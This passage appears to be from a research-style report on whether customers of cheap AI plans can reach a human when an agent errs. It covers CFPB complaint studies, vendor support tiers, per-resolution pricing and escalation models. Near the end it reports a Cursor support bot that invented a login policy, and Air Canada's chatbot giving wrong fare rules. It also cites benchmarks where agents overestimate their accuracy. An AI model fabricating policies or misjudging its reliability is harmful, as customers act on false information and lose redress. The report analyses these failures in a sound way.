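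The gap barely existed while Barack Obama was president and grew under Donald Trump. Payouts began to fall around the time of the 2016 election, before the agency's leadership changed. Haendler and Heimer suggested that companies expected a friendlier regulator and became less accommodating, especially to customers who brought in less revenue. They compared this to banks' service tiers, but had no direct evidence for it. They also didn't know how much companies paid or which complaints deserved a payment, and a county's average income is only a rough guide to one customer's income.

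Their later paper, *The Hidden Costs of Financial Services* (Haendler and Heimer, 2025), points to a different explanation. This time they had confidential CFPB data on nearly two million complaints, of which the successful ones received $1,470 on average. They found little evidence that differences between companies drove the results. Customers with higher incomes and more education were more likely to ask explicitly for a refund, allege fraud and attach documents, and companies responded better to complaints like these.

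In 2021 they had found no difference in how often customers mentioned wanting their money back. But at the time they could search only the descriptions customers had agreed to publish, which covered 39% of complaints, so the newer result probably deserves more weight.

Paying the customers who push hardest and giving the rest an explanation fits the redress motive fairly well, because the company pays out less in total, much as in Dukes and Zhu's model. Saving staff time is a weaker explanation, because the company is expected to answer every forwarded complaint in writing whether or not it pays. A more innocent possibility is that a claim with documents is easier to verify.

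When the CFPB reviewed companies' responses to complaints and sent them confidential reports on the deficiencies, customers got more money back, but those with higher incomes and more education benefited disproportionately. In *The Hidden Costs of Financial Services* (2025), a podcast about the paper from the law firm Ballard Spahr, Haendler and Heimer suggest flagging badly written complaints that may be valid, so that someone reviews them again.

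These customers had all complained to the company through a federal agency, which most users of a cheap AI plan couldn't do, and the outcomes were still unequal. So giving everyone a way to escalate wouldn't necessarily give them the same chance of having an error corrected. For that, the employee who takes the case might also have to ask for the missing facts or look them up in the agent's records.

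### How much is at stake in a complaint

The CFPB's *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026) gives some idea of how much a company might save when a customer gives up. The last column shows the money that companies reported paying in 2025 divided by the number of complaints received, including those that led to no payment.

| Product | Complaints received | Share closed with a payment | Money paid per complaint |
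|---|---|---|---|
| Checking or savings account | 104,200 | 10% | $573 |
| Credit card | 114,100 | 12% | $182 |
| Money transfer or virtual currency | 102,900 | 2% | $159 |
| Prepaid card | 10,300 | 14% | $74 |
| Payday loan | 3,500 | 2% | $5 |

For a bank account, $573 is far more than a phone call would cost. In 92% of the bank-account complaints, the customer said they had already tried to resolve the issue with the company, so these cases are unusually difficult. An ordinary call, about opening hours for example, involves no refund. The redress motive is therefore likely to be strongest in disputes about money, which is also when a customer most needs somebody with authority.

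The table doesn't show a simple pattern of worse treatment for products that poorer people use. Prepaid cards, which can replace a bank account, had the highest share of payments. Money transfers had a low share, and customers complained of long waits and difficulty reaching live agents. However, many of those complaints came from people whom scammers had tricked into sending money, and companies often denied liability.

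The report's state figures allow a rough check on whether the gap persists. In Mississippi, West Virginia and Louisiana, three of the poorest states, companies paid an average of $69 per bank-account complaint in 2025, though the average in Arkansas, also a poor state, was $619. In Massachusetts, New Jersey and Maryland, three of the richest, the average was $887. People with more money can lose more of it, and a few large refunds can change a state's average a lot, so this comparison is much weaker evidence about fairness than Haendler and Heimer's payout rates.

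### A flood of complaints and fewer public details

Complaints to the CFPB have risen sharply since those studies, from 1.7 million in 2023 to 3.2 million in 2024 and 6.6 million in 2025. Credit reporting accounted for 88% of the 2025 total. The CFPB says the rise coincided with language models and AI agents that "empower bad actors" to send duplicate and spurious complaints. It says the volume makes it harder to help real customers and to use complaints to spot risks.

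Companies returned about 470,000 of the 2025 complaints, roughly 8% of those the agency sent them, because they suspected fraud. A single credit-reporting company made over 90% of these returns, so the figure depends heavily on that company's judgement. It may also understate how many complaints were spurious, since a complaint can be spurious without anyone proving it.

AI could also help honest customers. A chatbot can clearly ask for a refund and list the supporting documents for someone who has never written a complaint. If Haendler and Heimer are right about what makes companies pay, this could narrow the gap between richer and poorer customers, unless companies start to give less weight to well-written complaints because so many are automated.

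The agency has made filing a complaint harder. In June 2026 it announced that it had added two-factor login and planned to check addresses, according to Orrick (2026), a law firm. It also tells people with credit-report errors to use all their dispute rights with the credit-reporting company before filing. These steps should stop some false complaints, but each also adds hassle for people with real ones.

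Relief rates may be falling too. The Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, reports that the rate in Alabama dropped from 49% to 35% after the agency's leadership changed, while complaints rose by 106%. If both figures cover the same months, the number of Alabamians who got relief rose by almost half. The lower rate could reflect a larger share of weak or duplicate complaints, or less pressure on companies.

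In August 2026 the CFPB stopped publishing customers' own descriptions of their problems, arguing that they were unverified, one-sided and of minimal use. It still collects complaints and reviews companies' responses, according to the Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, and the descriptions it has already published will remain available. Pluta (2026), who once ran the agency's complaints office, objected to the change in *I Led the Team That Built the CFPB's Complaint Database*. Jacobs (2026), a ProPublica reporter, recounts repeatedly using the descriptions in investigations in *The Federal Agency That’s Supposed to Protect Consumers Just Made Another Business-Friendly Move*.

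The decision will also limit research on access to human help. The public data still include the product and the outcome, but not the customer's own account, which is usually where someone explains that they couldn't get past a chatbot. Studies that depend on reading complaints, such as Birkenmaier and Stratman's *Consumers' Basic Bank Account Complaints and Their Financial Hardships*, will be harder to repeat with new cases.

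### Is worse service better than none?

Defenders of cheap digital accounts can argue that many customers would otherwise have no account. Suppose a small account earns a bank 30 a year and costs 20 to run through an app. If full human support costs another 15, the bank loses 5 on each account and won't offer it. A customer who had no account before is then better off with the app alone, even if they sometimes get stuck. But a customer whose branch account the bank replaces with an app loses human help they used to have. The argument is therefore stronger when a larger share of app customers are new to banking.

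Begley and Purnanandam (2020), in *Color and Credit*, studied a similar trade-off in mortgages. They used about 170,000 complaints made to the CFPB from 2012 to 2016, across 16,309 zip codes, as a measure of bad service, mis-selling and fraud. A one-standard-deviation increase in an area's minority share was associated with 16% more complaints, and a comparable difference in income with 8% more.

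Begley and Purnanandam then looked at the Community Reinvestment Act, a 1977 law that presses banks to lend in neighbourhoods where the median income is below 80% of the metropolitan area's. Within each metropolitan area, they compared zip codes where most people lived in such neighbourhoods with similar zip codes that had none. The targeted areas produced about 25% more complaints. The difference was about 35% where the minority share was above the median and practically zero where it was below. They conclude that pressure to make more loans led banks to treat borrowers worse.

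The banks had lending targets to meet, and nobody was checking service quality as closely. That explanation isn't one of the three motives, but saving on service costs could still have played a part if banks met the targets by spending less on each borrower. The study can't isolate human help because its measure also includes hidden fees and aggressive debt collection. Complaint numbers also partly reflect who is inclined to complain. The study also doesn't show whether the extra borrowers would have preferred no mortgage to a badly run one.

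Similarly, if a government or company measured success by how many people had access to an AI agent, it could reach its target with free plans that offer no help when the agent fails.

Banks could also offer something between full support and none. Customers complained to the CFPB in 2025 that they couldn't access money they had deposited, and for someone living on their wages, a mistaken hold can cost more than the account is worth to them in a year. If the bank kept people available only for frozen money and suspected fraud, at a cost of 3 per account instead of 15, it would still make 7 a year on the small account. An AI company could similarly reserve human help on its free plan for cases where the agent has moved money or done something the user can't undo.

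## What do AI and software companies charge for human help?

AI companies rarely sell human help separately. They usually include it in paid plans but not free ones, and some answer faster for customers who pay more. Companies that sell customer-service agents to other businesses charge for some handovers to a person, which affects whether a business profits from letting its customers reach one.

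Support desks provide most of the help in these plans. Their staff may be able to refund a subscription or restore an account, but often can't reverse what an agent has done in another company's booking system. So a plan with human support doesn't necessarily include human escalation.

### Anthropic's support contacts

On Anthropic's Enterprise plan, most employees of a customer organisation can't contact Anthropic's staff. Since June 8, 2026, the organisation's owners have been able to choose who can, according to Anthropic's *Designate support contacts for human support*. They pick groups of "support contacts", such as a central IT team, and everyone else gets AI support. Admins and owners already had access and are included by default, so the main effect was to let organisations add or remove people. An organisation can also switch the feature off, and then none of its users can reach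 a person.

The table shows the arrangements in November 2026, according to Anthropic's *How to get support*. The AI bot is Intercom's Fin.

| User | Help from Anthropic |
|---|---|
| Free user | AI bot, plus help with deleting an account |
| Pro, Max or Ultra subscriber | AI bot, then staff |
| Owner on the Team plan | AI bot, then staff |
| Other member on the Team plan | AI bot; an owner can contact staff for them |
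| Support contact on the Enterprise plan | AI bot, then staff |
| Other member on the Enterprise plan | AI bot; an owner or support contact can contact staff for them |

Anthropic's staff reply in writing, and no plan includes phone support. How quickly they reply depends on the plan and the severity of the problem, and some Enterprise customers can get priority in a serious outage.

An ordinary employee on the Enterprise plan therefore has less direct access to a person than an individual who pays for Pro. Steering can't easily explain this, because the employee's company already has the top business plan and Anthropic mentions no charge for adding contacts. Saving staff time is a better explanation, since a central IT team can answer simple questions itself and combine many reports of the same fault into one. But an employee whose agent has made a mistake must first persuade a colleague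 to pass the case on.

Cost is a weaker explanation for why an Enterprise customer can name anyone as a contact while a Team customer has to rely on its owners. Letting a Team customer name one other person would presumably cost Anthropic little. It would also help most small teams little, since their owner can forward the problem, so Anthropic can't gain much by withholding it.

A plan that includes human support also doesn't guarantee a prompt reply. *I've been waiting over a month for Anthropic support to respond* (Vecchioni, 2026) describes a dispute over charges for extra usage. Fin answered within two minutes but suggested a refund process that covered only subscriptions. Vecchioni asked for a human on March 7, followed up several times, and was still waiting in April. This is one customer's account, so it doesn't show how long people usually wait.

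### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI is less specific about who can reach a person. *How can I contact support?* gives no rule for which plans let a user move from the virtual assistant to a human. In June 2026, OpenAI's *Pricing* listed 24/7 priority support and service-level agreements (contractual promises about service) only under Enterprise. The benefits it listed for the Plus and Pro plans were mostly better models and higher usage limits. In September, OpenAI added a $500-a-month Pro plan, and the announcement in *ChatGPT release notes* mentioned more usage and a faster model but not better support.

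This makes steering unlikely on OpenAI's consumer plans. A company can't use human help to sell an upgrade unless customers know the upgrade includes it. OpenAI seems to separate its consumer plans by how much computing they include, and to use support as a selling point only for large organisations.

Some paying customers have trouble reaching support. In early November 2026, one thread title on OpenAI's community forum described a Plus user with "no confirmed escalation", and another asked for immediate human support because a whole organisation was locked out of its Business plan. Another user reported a hacked account, a large unauthorised purchase and no response from support. These posts can't show how common the problem is.

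Google advertises human help as a reason to subscribe. It says members of Google One, a subscription that also includes extra storage, can contact its experts by phone, chat or email. In 2024 Google told users without a plan that only Google One members could contact those experts. Google now presents its AI plans on the Google One site, so subscribers to those plans presumably get the same help.

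Google's rule may be meant to save on staff or to sell memberships. Phone support for everyone with a free Google account would be very expensive, so cost alone could explain the rule. Someone who needs help once may be able to join for a month and then cancel, so a single contact would cost no more than one month's fee.

### Faster replies and deeper help

Smaller AI companies often charge more for quicker replies. Axiom.ai, which sells browser automation, says in *Need help?* that it tries to reply the same day to customers on its Pro Max and Ultimate plans, and within two business days to those on other paid plans. My AskAI, which sells AI support agents, promises in *Support* that a human will reply within two working days on its Pro plan and within one on its Scale plan.

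These targets don't show whether either company delays replies on purpose, because a small team that answers its highest-paying customers first will also keep the others waiting.

My AskAI also limits what its staff will do on the Pro plan. They respond to bugs in the product, but they don't help with "answer debugging" or with tasks that the agent performs badly. A shop whose agent keeps misquoting the returns policy would have to find the cause itself. Such work takes skilled staff time, so cost could easily explain the limit. But the shop's customers, who had no say in which plan it bought, would still get the wrong answer.

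Other companies start offering human help at different plan levels. Caffeine, an AI app builder, accepts support requests on all its paid plans and sends free users to a Discord community, where its team is also active. Tidio, another seller of support agents, helps customers by email on its $63 plan and by live chat from $300 a month, according to its *Customer service plans, with or without AI*.

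At Zapier, which automates work between apps, access to live support may depend on usage as well as on the plan. House Lift (2026), in *Can't reach live agent support*, complained that Zapier's chatbot kept prompting them to upgrade to the Professional plan, which they already had. Another forum user replied that live support requires a Professional plan with at least 2,000 tasks, but that person didn't speak for Zapier, so the threshold is unconfirmed. Heavier users bring in more revenue to pay for support, which could explain such a threshold but not the chatbot's failure to mention it.

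### Three dollars for a person

Smith.ai charges a published price for each human contact. Its AI receptionist answers phone calls for other businesses and can pass them to Smith.ai's staff. Since November 20, 2025, Smith.ai has charged the business an extra $3 when a caller asks for a person, according to Miller's *Live Agent Handoff for AI Receptionist Calls*. The same charge applies when a person checks a new caller's contact details, makes a booking that the AI can't make, or takes over a type of call that the business has chosen. The fee doesn't depend on how long the call lasts.

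Smith.ai charges nothing extra if its AI fails and a person has to step in, or if the call goes to the business's own team. Smith.ai therefore pays for the failures its system detects, which gives it a reason to reduce them. But the business probably pays for errors the system misses. If the AI records the wrong appointment date and the caller asks for a person to correct it, the published rules seem to treat this as a caller's request, for which the business pays $3.

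The business can also control which kinds of calls reach Smith.ai's staff. If 200 callers a month asked for a person, switching off that option would save the business $600 a month, and the callers wouldn't know why they couldn't reach one.

The $3 price looks close to cost, since it pays for ten minutes of an employee's time at a wage of $18 an hour. This is some evidence that the price isn't meant to steer customers. Smith.ai's pricing also shows that charging per contact for human help is practical for short calls, though recovering a cancelled hotel room would take longer and cost more.

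### Paying when the AI succeeds

Many sellers of AI support agents charge only when the agent resolves a case. They need a rule for whether a case counts as resolved when the customer stops replying, because the customer may have got the right answer or given up.

Intercom charges $0.99 for each resolution by its AI agent, Fin, whether the resolution is confirmed or assumed. A resolution is confirmed if the customer says that the answer helped, and assumed if the customer leaves after Fin's last answer without asking for more help. Intercom doesn't charge when a customer fails to answer a request for clarification. This gives it a slight reason to prefer an agent that answers right away over one that first asks a clarifying question, such as which booking the customer means.

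SparrowDesk charges for an assumed resolution once the customer has been silent for 24 hours. Intercom used the same period in April 2025 and called the result a "soft resolution", according to its *Fin resolutions*.

Zendesk says it also has a language model read the conversation after 72 hours without a follow-up and judge whether the agent satisfied the request. It calls the resolution "verified" if so and "contained" if not. Forrester's *Zendesk Relate 2026 Showed Why Agentic Customer Service Starts With Knowledge* reports that customers pay for verified resolutions. Robylon (2026), a vendor that writes about Zendesk's pricing, dates the current rules to May 2026 and says that contained resolutions and cases finished by a human are now free.

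The change addresses an old complaint. In the community thread *We are excited to launch AI agents and automated resolutions!* (2024), a Zendesk customer objected to paying $1.50 whenever someone simply left a conversation with the bot. Such cases made up about 60% of that customer's "automated resolutions", though some of those people had probably found what they needed.

Even the newer check would probably miss the wrong hotel cancellation, because in the conversation the language model reads, the traveller asks for a cancellation and the agent confirms one. If the traveller discovered the mistake after four days, the travel site could already owe Zendesk for a verified resolution.

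The table compares what a business pays the agent's seller in each situation, beyond any basic charge. It leaves out the wages of the business's own staff.

| What happens | Fin | Zendesk | SparrowDesk | Smith.ai | Tidio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer goes silent after an answer | $0.99 | A fee if the check finds the case resolved | A fee after 24 hours | Nothing | One conversation |
| Customer asks for a person and gets one | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | $3 | One conversation |
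| The agent fails and a person takes over | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | One conversation |
| The agent completes a planned handover | $0.99 | Nothing | Nothing | $3 | One conversation |

Tidio charges more for a plan with its AI agent than for the same number of conversations handled only by people. But on a plan with the agent, handing a conversation to a person costs nothing extra, because each conversation counts once towards the plan's limit whether the agent, a person, or both handle it. Tidio offers pricing per resolution only on its top plan, by agreement.

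Even when handovers are free, the business still has to pay the person who helps the customer. If that help costs $10 and a customer using Fin gives up instead of reaching a person, the business pays Intercom $0.99 and saves $9.01. With 50 such customers a month, the business would save about $450 and Intercom would earn about $50 more. Under Zendesk's newer rules, Zendesk should earn nothing from a customer who visibly gives up, but the business would save the full $10.

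Both companies also have reasons to avoid this. The business may lose a customer worth far more than $10, and Intercom may lose a client whose customers are angry. The incentives come from published prices, and large clients may negotiate different terms. A researcher could test whether the incentives change behaviour by comparing how often a business's agent handed cases over before and after the business switched to a different kind of contract.

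Intercom has removed one reason to avoid handovers. It used to charge only if no human was involved, so it earned nothing when Fin gathered the details of a disputed transaction and passed the case to a person for confirmation. Intercom argued that this pricing ignored useful work, and it now charges $0.99 for planned handovers too. A business using Fin pays that fee on top of its staff costs, but if an employee costs $30 an hour, Fin has to save only two minutes of their time to cover the fee.

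### Transcripts, logs and approvals

Companies can also restrict the tools that people use to find an agent's mistakes. *Hiding Conversations Behind the Pro Plan*, a user review on WordPress.org, describes an update to a plugin that answers customers' questions with AI. After the update, the free version, which the reviewer had been using, still sent replies, up to a limit of 100, but site owners needed a Pro subscription to read them.

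This case is the closest one here to IBM's slowed-down printer. The feature already existed, it came back if the user upgraded, and storing 100 short conversations costs almost nothing, so protecting the price of the Pro plan is a likely motive. But this is only one user's account, and the developer may have had other reasons. The change could also hurt sales, since the reviewer complained that nobody could now judge whether the AI was worth paying for.

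OpenAI's Business and Enterprise plans differ in similar ways. Both include the same agent, but Enterprise adds finer control over what each employee may do and lets a company export activity logs to its own monitoring software, according to eesel AI's *ChatGPT for Work pricing*, a vendor's guide. Business admins have some audit logs, but by default they can't see members' private chats, and they can't export the workspace's data themselves, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business*. A small firm investigating an email that an agent sent by mistake might have to ask the employee for the conversation.

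Limits on what admins can see also protect employees' privacy, so more access isn't always better. Large organisations probably value exportable logs much more than small ones do, which would make versioning profitable. But since August 24, 2026, OpenAI has limited new Business subscriptions to 200 seats. Larger customers must buy Enterprise anyway, so OpenAI has less to gain by withholding logs from smaller ones. The cost of running the export system and supporting the companies that use it may explain more of the difference between the plans.

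Companies have mostly kept approval steps when moving an agent to a cheaper plan, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT Wallet. OpenAI also lets people approve important actions by ChatGPT Work, its agent for longer tasks, according to the *ChatGPT Business catatan rilis*. Keeping these steps takes no staff time and probably reduces payment disputes.

### Agents reach cheap plans before people do

Agents that act for users have spread quickly to cheaper plans. OpenAI's personal agents, Dots, can browse the web, send emails and make purchases. OpenAI launched them on September 29, 2026 for Pro subscribers, who pay at least $100 a month, and for its more expensive Business seats. Nine weeks later, it extended them to Plus subscribers, who pay $20 a month, and to standard Business seats, and turned them on by default for Enterprise customers, according to OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*.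 ChatGPT Work had reached free users of the desktop app in July, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI pairs its GPT-5.6 public rollout with ChatGPT Work*.

Cost explains the timing of Dots well. According to *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI had described them as "compute-heavy", and an executive had said that a wider release would need a breakthrough in efficiency. OpenAI then released GPT-6.2 Sol, which costs about a seventh as much as GPT-6 Astra on harder everyday tasks, and extended Dots to the cheaper plan within weeks. However, it had also wanted time to test them with its keenest users.

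Human help doesn't get cheaper in the same way, so a company can profitably add an agent to a $20 plan long before it can afford to staff that plan fully. A rough calculation suggests that the cost depends heavily on which cases staff handle. OpenAI counts 1.2 billion weekly users. If 1 in 100 of them needed a person each week, at $10 a case, human help would cost about $6.2 billion a year. If OpenAI offered it only for serious errors by an agent, and 1 in 10,000 users had one each week, it would cost about $62 million. Those rates are invented, and a serious error could cost far more than $10 to fix. But even at $100 a case, help with serious errors would cost about $620 million a year, compared with the $45 billion that OpenAI reportedly expects to burn this year. Cost is a good reason not to offer everyone unlimited human support, but a much weaker reason to have nobody available when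 an agent has spent a user's money by mistake.

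## What happens to an agent's errors when nobody can take the case?

If nobody can take the case, an agent's error remains unless the agent, the user or another company can undo it. The user usually bears most of the harm. But some errors cost less than the staff time needed to fix them, so how much a cheap plan loses by not including human help depends on which cases an agent should hand over.

### When a handover is worth its cost

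Suppose an agent is wrong about a case with probability $q$, and an uncorrected error does harm worth $H$. A person costs $c$ and always puts the case right. If the agent acts alone, the expected harm is $qH$. Handing the case over is worthwhile when that exceeds the cost of the person:

$$qH > c, \quad \text{or} \quad q > \frac{c}{H}.$$

If asking a person costs $6 and an error does $100 of harm, the agent should hand over any case where its chance of being wrong is above 6%. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) derive the same rule in terms of confidence, which here means the agent should act alone only if it is at least 94% sure. They also prove that the expected cost rises the more an agent over- or underestimates its own accuracy.

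A company that bears only a share $s$ of the harm compares $qsH$ with $c$, so its threshold is

$$q > \frac{c}{sH}.$$

A company that bears 80% of the harm hands a case to a person when the risk of error exceeds 7.5%, which is close to the efficient threshold. One that bears 20% waits until the risk exceeds 30%. If the agent has a 20% chance of being wrong, the expected harm is $20, so paying $6 for a person would save $14 on average. But the second company expects to bear only $4 of that harm, so it lets the agent act and leaves the customer with an expected loss of $16.

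### Why the company's share may be lower on cheap plans

An uncorrected error often costs a company money mainly because the customer might leave. Suppose one customer in ten leaves after a $100 error. If a premium customer would have brought in another $800 of profit, the company expects to lose $80, so $s$ is 0.8. If a basic customer would have brought in $200, $s$ is 0.2. For a free user who brings in almost nothing, $s$ could be close to zero. A company that bears less than 6% of the harm wouldn't pay for a person to take the case even if it knew the agent was wrong.

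Large customers may also have contracts that promise compensation, and richer bank customers are better at getting money back when they complain. If a contract pays an agent's seller only for cases closed without a person, the seller has another reason to avoid handing cases to one.

So a company could hand over fewer cases on its cheap plan even if it didn't want to sell upgrades. This is an inference from the model, because companies don't publish what uncorrected errors cost them on each plan. The difference could also be small, because customers on cheap plans may find it easier to leave, and an angry post from one of them can put off many others.

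### Nobody knows exactly how often the agent is wrong

The error rate $q$ depends on what counts as an error. *CXBench* (2026) tests agents on customer-service tasks in regulated industries. In banking, seven models reached the right outcome in 94.3% of runs, but they did so while following every required step in only 5.7%. So $q$ is 5.7%, just below the 6% threshold, if only wrong outcomes count as errors, and 94.3% if skipped steps count too. The harm from a skipped step varies. In the insurance tasks, agents often broke a rule that required them to read a policy summary before checking whether someone had the authority to report a claim, and getting that order wrong may hurt nobody.

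Serious errors can be much rarer than ordinary ones. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026) describes a customer-support agent in commercial use. Experts found at least one error in 9.3% of its interactions, compared with 25.9% in the control group. They found critical errors in 0.7% of the conversation segments they assessed. At that rate, paying someone $6 per case to check for critical errors would be worthwhile only if each critical error did more than about $860 of harm.

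A company doesn't have to check every case, however, because customers can point out many of the errors. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 bookings and gets 50 wrong. Having a person check all 1,000 would cost $6,000 and prevent $5,000 of harm, so it isn't worthwhile. Now suppose 40 of the customers with wrong bookings complain, and so do 40 whose bookings are fine. Having a person check only these 80 costs $480 and prevents $4,000 of harm, provided it isn't too late to fix the bookings.

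Among the customers who object, the chance of an error is 50%, well above even the 30% threshold. A company that bore just over 12% of the harm would gain by helping them. If a company turns them away, it probably bears very little of the harm, expects many more unfounded objections, or has another motive, such as selling upgrades or avoiding refunds. A low average error rate is therefore a poor reason to refuse customers who ask for a person.

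### When the person may be wrong too

We have assumed so far that the person always corrects the error. Early research on when a model should hold back made a similar simplification by giving every handover the same fixed penalty. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) argued that the decision should also depend on how good the human is at that kind of case, an approach it called "learning to defer". If a model is unsure about a rare form of melanoma but the doctor is even worse at spotting it, the model should make the diagnosis. If the doctor's decisions are biased against some group of patients, a less biased model should probably hand the doctor fewer of that group's cases.

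Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, put this into an exact rule. If all errors are equally bad and asking is free, the model should defer when the expert is at least as likely as the model to be right. *Realizable $H$-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) shows how later work adds a fixed cost for asking. If a person gets the case wrong with probability $e$, a company should hand it over when

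$$q > \frac{c}{sH} + e.$$

The table gives the thresholds for a $6 person and a $100 error.

| Company's share of the harm | Person never wrong | Person wrong 5% of the time | Person wrong 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6% | 11% | 26% |
| 80% | 7.5% | 12.5% | 27.5% |
| 20% | 30% | 35% | 50% |

Poorly trained staff weaken the case for offering human fallback on any plan. They also make it easier for a company to justify removing that fallback, even though the company chose how much to spend on training.

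Mozannar and Sontag's work also suggests a risk in selling the same model with and without human fallback. They train the model and the deferral rule together, so the model can specialise in cases where the expert is weak. In one of their examples, the expert classifies the larger of two groups perfectly, so the best simple model learns to handle only the smaller group. That model could do badly on most cases if a company sold it on a plan without the expert. Today's general-purpose agents aren't usually trained this way, but a company that tuned an agent around its support staff should test the agent again before offering it without that support.

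### Do agents recognise when to hand over?

Agents often misjudge when to hand a case to a human, but they have improved quickly. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight models on predictions such as whether a hotel guest would cancel or a lender would approve a loan. They told each model how accurate a simple statistical rule was for that kind of case, asked for a prediction, and then asked whether to act on the prediction or pass the case to a human.

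The models differed widely in when they escalated. GPT-5-mini became more likely to act than to escalate once the accuracy passed about 53%, and the smaller GPT-5-nano once it passed about 91%. Two other models would have escalated more than half the cases even at 100%, according to the fitted trend. A threshold of 53% makes sense only if an error costs about twice as much as asking a person, but in the example above it costs almost 17 times as much.

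Without the accuracy figure, the models overestimated their own accuracy in 66% of the comparisons. Instructions helped some of them. When DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju told GPT-5-mini that a wrong answer was four times as bad as escalating, and let it reason for longer, its share of correct decisions rose from 65% to 87%. They also trained a small open model to work out which choice had the better expected outcome. It made almost no mistakes when it had the accuracy figure, but a real agent would rarely have that figure, and without it the model was right only about 84% of the time.

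A company could use the same kind of instruction to set different thresholds for different plans, or it could take the decision away from the model. In the customer-service system that *Evidence-in-the-Loop* (2026) describes, the model's signals can suggest a handover, but fixed rules determine whether it happens. If the rules for a cheap plan never allowed a handover, the agent's judgement, however good, would make little difference.

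In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) tested whether coding agents ask for missing information. They removed, made vague or contradicted three to five necessary details in each of 300 programming and database tasks. The agent could ask a simulated human, who answered only questions about a real gap. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 91% of the database tasks when it had all the information, but 39% when it had to decide what to ask. On the programming tasks, its success rate fell from 69% to 9%.

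By December 2026 the best models were doing far better. On Scale Labs' current leaderboard for the test, *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Muse Wonder scores about 80 and Claude Fable 5.2 about 77. The scoring has probably changed, since Claude Opus 4.6 scores 38 there and scored 24% overall in the original results, but the improvement since the spring is still large. A task appears to count as solved if any of three attempts succeeds, whereas an agent cancelling a hotel room gets one attempt.

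Trinh and colleagues kept only tasks that the models almost never solved without the simulated human, so even a perfect score wouldn't help an agent with nobody to ask. In practice, the user could supply some of the missing details, but only the company could issue a refund or make certain decisions.

Real people are also less helpful than simulated ones. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) tests agents on planning tasks such as scheduling drivers. After an agent produced a wrong plan, 43% of human participants' replies left out the fact that would have corrected it, compared with 7% of a standard simulated user's replies. Four leading models started with an unworkable plan in 58–98% of the tasks when information was missing, and in 5–28% when they had all the facts. The models' questions were only slightly more likely to uncover facts that would change the best plan than facts that wouldn't.

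Agents can also transfer cases to humans too readily. *CUEing User Simulators* (2026) lists premature transfers and repeated transfers that trap the customer as a common type of failure. In an example from *XYEval* (2026), an airline's agent correctly refuses to compensate a passenger for a completed flight, then transfers the case when the passenger demands a supervisor. *XYEval* treats this as a failure, and the transfer does waste an employee's time if the airline's records are right. But an employee may be the only one who can discover that the records are wrong, so training agents to avoid every such transfer could shut out some customers with valid claims.

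Counting how often an agent offers human help can be misleading too. *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (2026) reports a randomised test of a redesigned assistant on about 2,700 users. The share of replies that offered a human fell from 9.6% to 2.5%, and the share that transferred a user who had asked for one fell from 5.6% to 3.1%. But the overall handover rate fell only from 8.6% to 8.2%. An auditor who read only the assistant's replies would have wrongly concluded that the company had cut back human help.

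### What people added at Taobao

In the Taobao experiment, when the monitoring software passed a chat to a person because the agent couldn't solve the problem, customers rated the chat about as highly as comparable chats that a person had handled throughout. The conversations took 19% longer. Without a human fallback, these customers, 44% of those the agent served, would presumably have left without a solution or tried to contact Taobao some other way.

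Workers did much less for customers who were already frustrated. Wang and colleagues report that these chats took 41% longer than comparable chats handled by humans and scored almost one point lower on a five-point scale. After taking over, workers sent about 11% fewer messages than in the technical cases and were less likely to suggest something the customer hadn't asked for. They showed about as much empathy as in other cases.

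When workers took over a chat on their own initiative, customers came back about the same issue 3 percentage points less often than after comparable human-handled chats, although this difference could be chance. Workers usually stepped in earlier in these chats, before the customer was very annoyed. The same employee may therefore be less effective under a plan that offers a person only after several failed attempts with the agent.

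When the agent finished a chat alone, customers returned about as often as they did after comparable chats handled by people, and the chats were about 65% shorter. Customers rated the agent's chats 0.86 points lower, which Wang and colleagues attribute to its style of communication. These results suggest that people add little to solving the problem in cases an agent can finish.

Every chat had a designated worker, so the experiment could not measure the effect of losing human fallback. To measure that, a company would have to withhold human help from a random group of customers and count how many errors remained uncorrected.

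### Fifteen months at Air Canada

Jake Moffatt's dispute with Air Canada shows that an error can last a long time even when a customer reaches several employees. This account comes from the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), and amounts are in Canadian dollars.

Moffatt's grandmother died on November 11, 2022. Air Canada's chatbot told Moffatt that customers could apply for its reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of buying a ticket. This was wrong, since the airline didn't accept applications after travel. Moffatt also phoned an employee that day to ask about the discount, but there is no evidence that they discussed applying later. Moffatt then bought tickets at full price and applied for a refund on November 17.

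Weeks of emails followed. On February 5, 2023, Moffatt sent Air Canada a screenshot of the chatbot's answer. Three days later an employee admitted the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the issue so it could update the chatbot. The airline still didn't pay the refund. On February 14, 2024, the tribunal ordered it to pay $812.02, fifteen months after the wrong answer and a year after the employee's admission.

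Moffatt noticed the error, and Air Canada could have reversed it at any time by paying. An employee recorded the problem for the benefit of later customers, but Moffatt went without the money, so the airline seems to have been better at reporting the fault than correcting it. Moffatt could reach an employee, but nobody with the authority to decide the case corrected the error.

The threshold above includes the $6 cost of having a person fix an error but leaves out the cost of redress, which for Air Canada would have been a $650.88 refund. A company may therefore leave an error alone to avoid paying redress, however cheap its staff are. Air Canada offered a $200 coupon, which would have covered about 31% of the loss at face value, but there was no evidence that Moffatt accepted it. If only one customer in ten took such a case to a tribunal and won the same amount as Moffatt, and the airline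 ignored the other nine, it would pay an average of about $81 per customer, or 12% of the harm.

### Three hours at Cursor

In April 2025, an AI support bot at Cursor, an AI coding tool, invented a company policy (Goldman, 2025, *A customer support AI went rogue*). Users had written to customer support because switching between devices logged them out. The bot, using the name "Sam", replied by email that this was "expected behavior" under a new login policy.

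Customers didn't realise the policy was false. They complained on Reddit and Hacker News that it would disrupt their work, and some said they were cancelling. A Cursor representative corrected the answer on Reddit about three hours later, according to the technology site dev.ua. Cofounder Michael Truell later apologised and said the company was investigating a bug that had logged people out.

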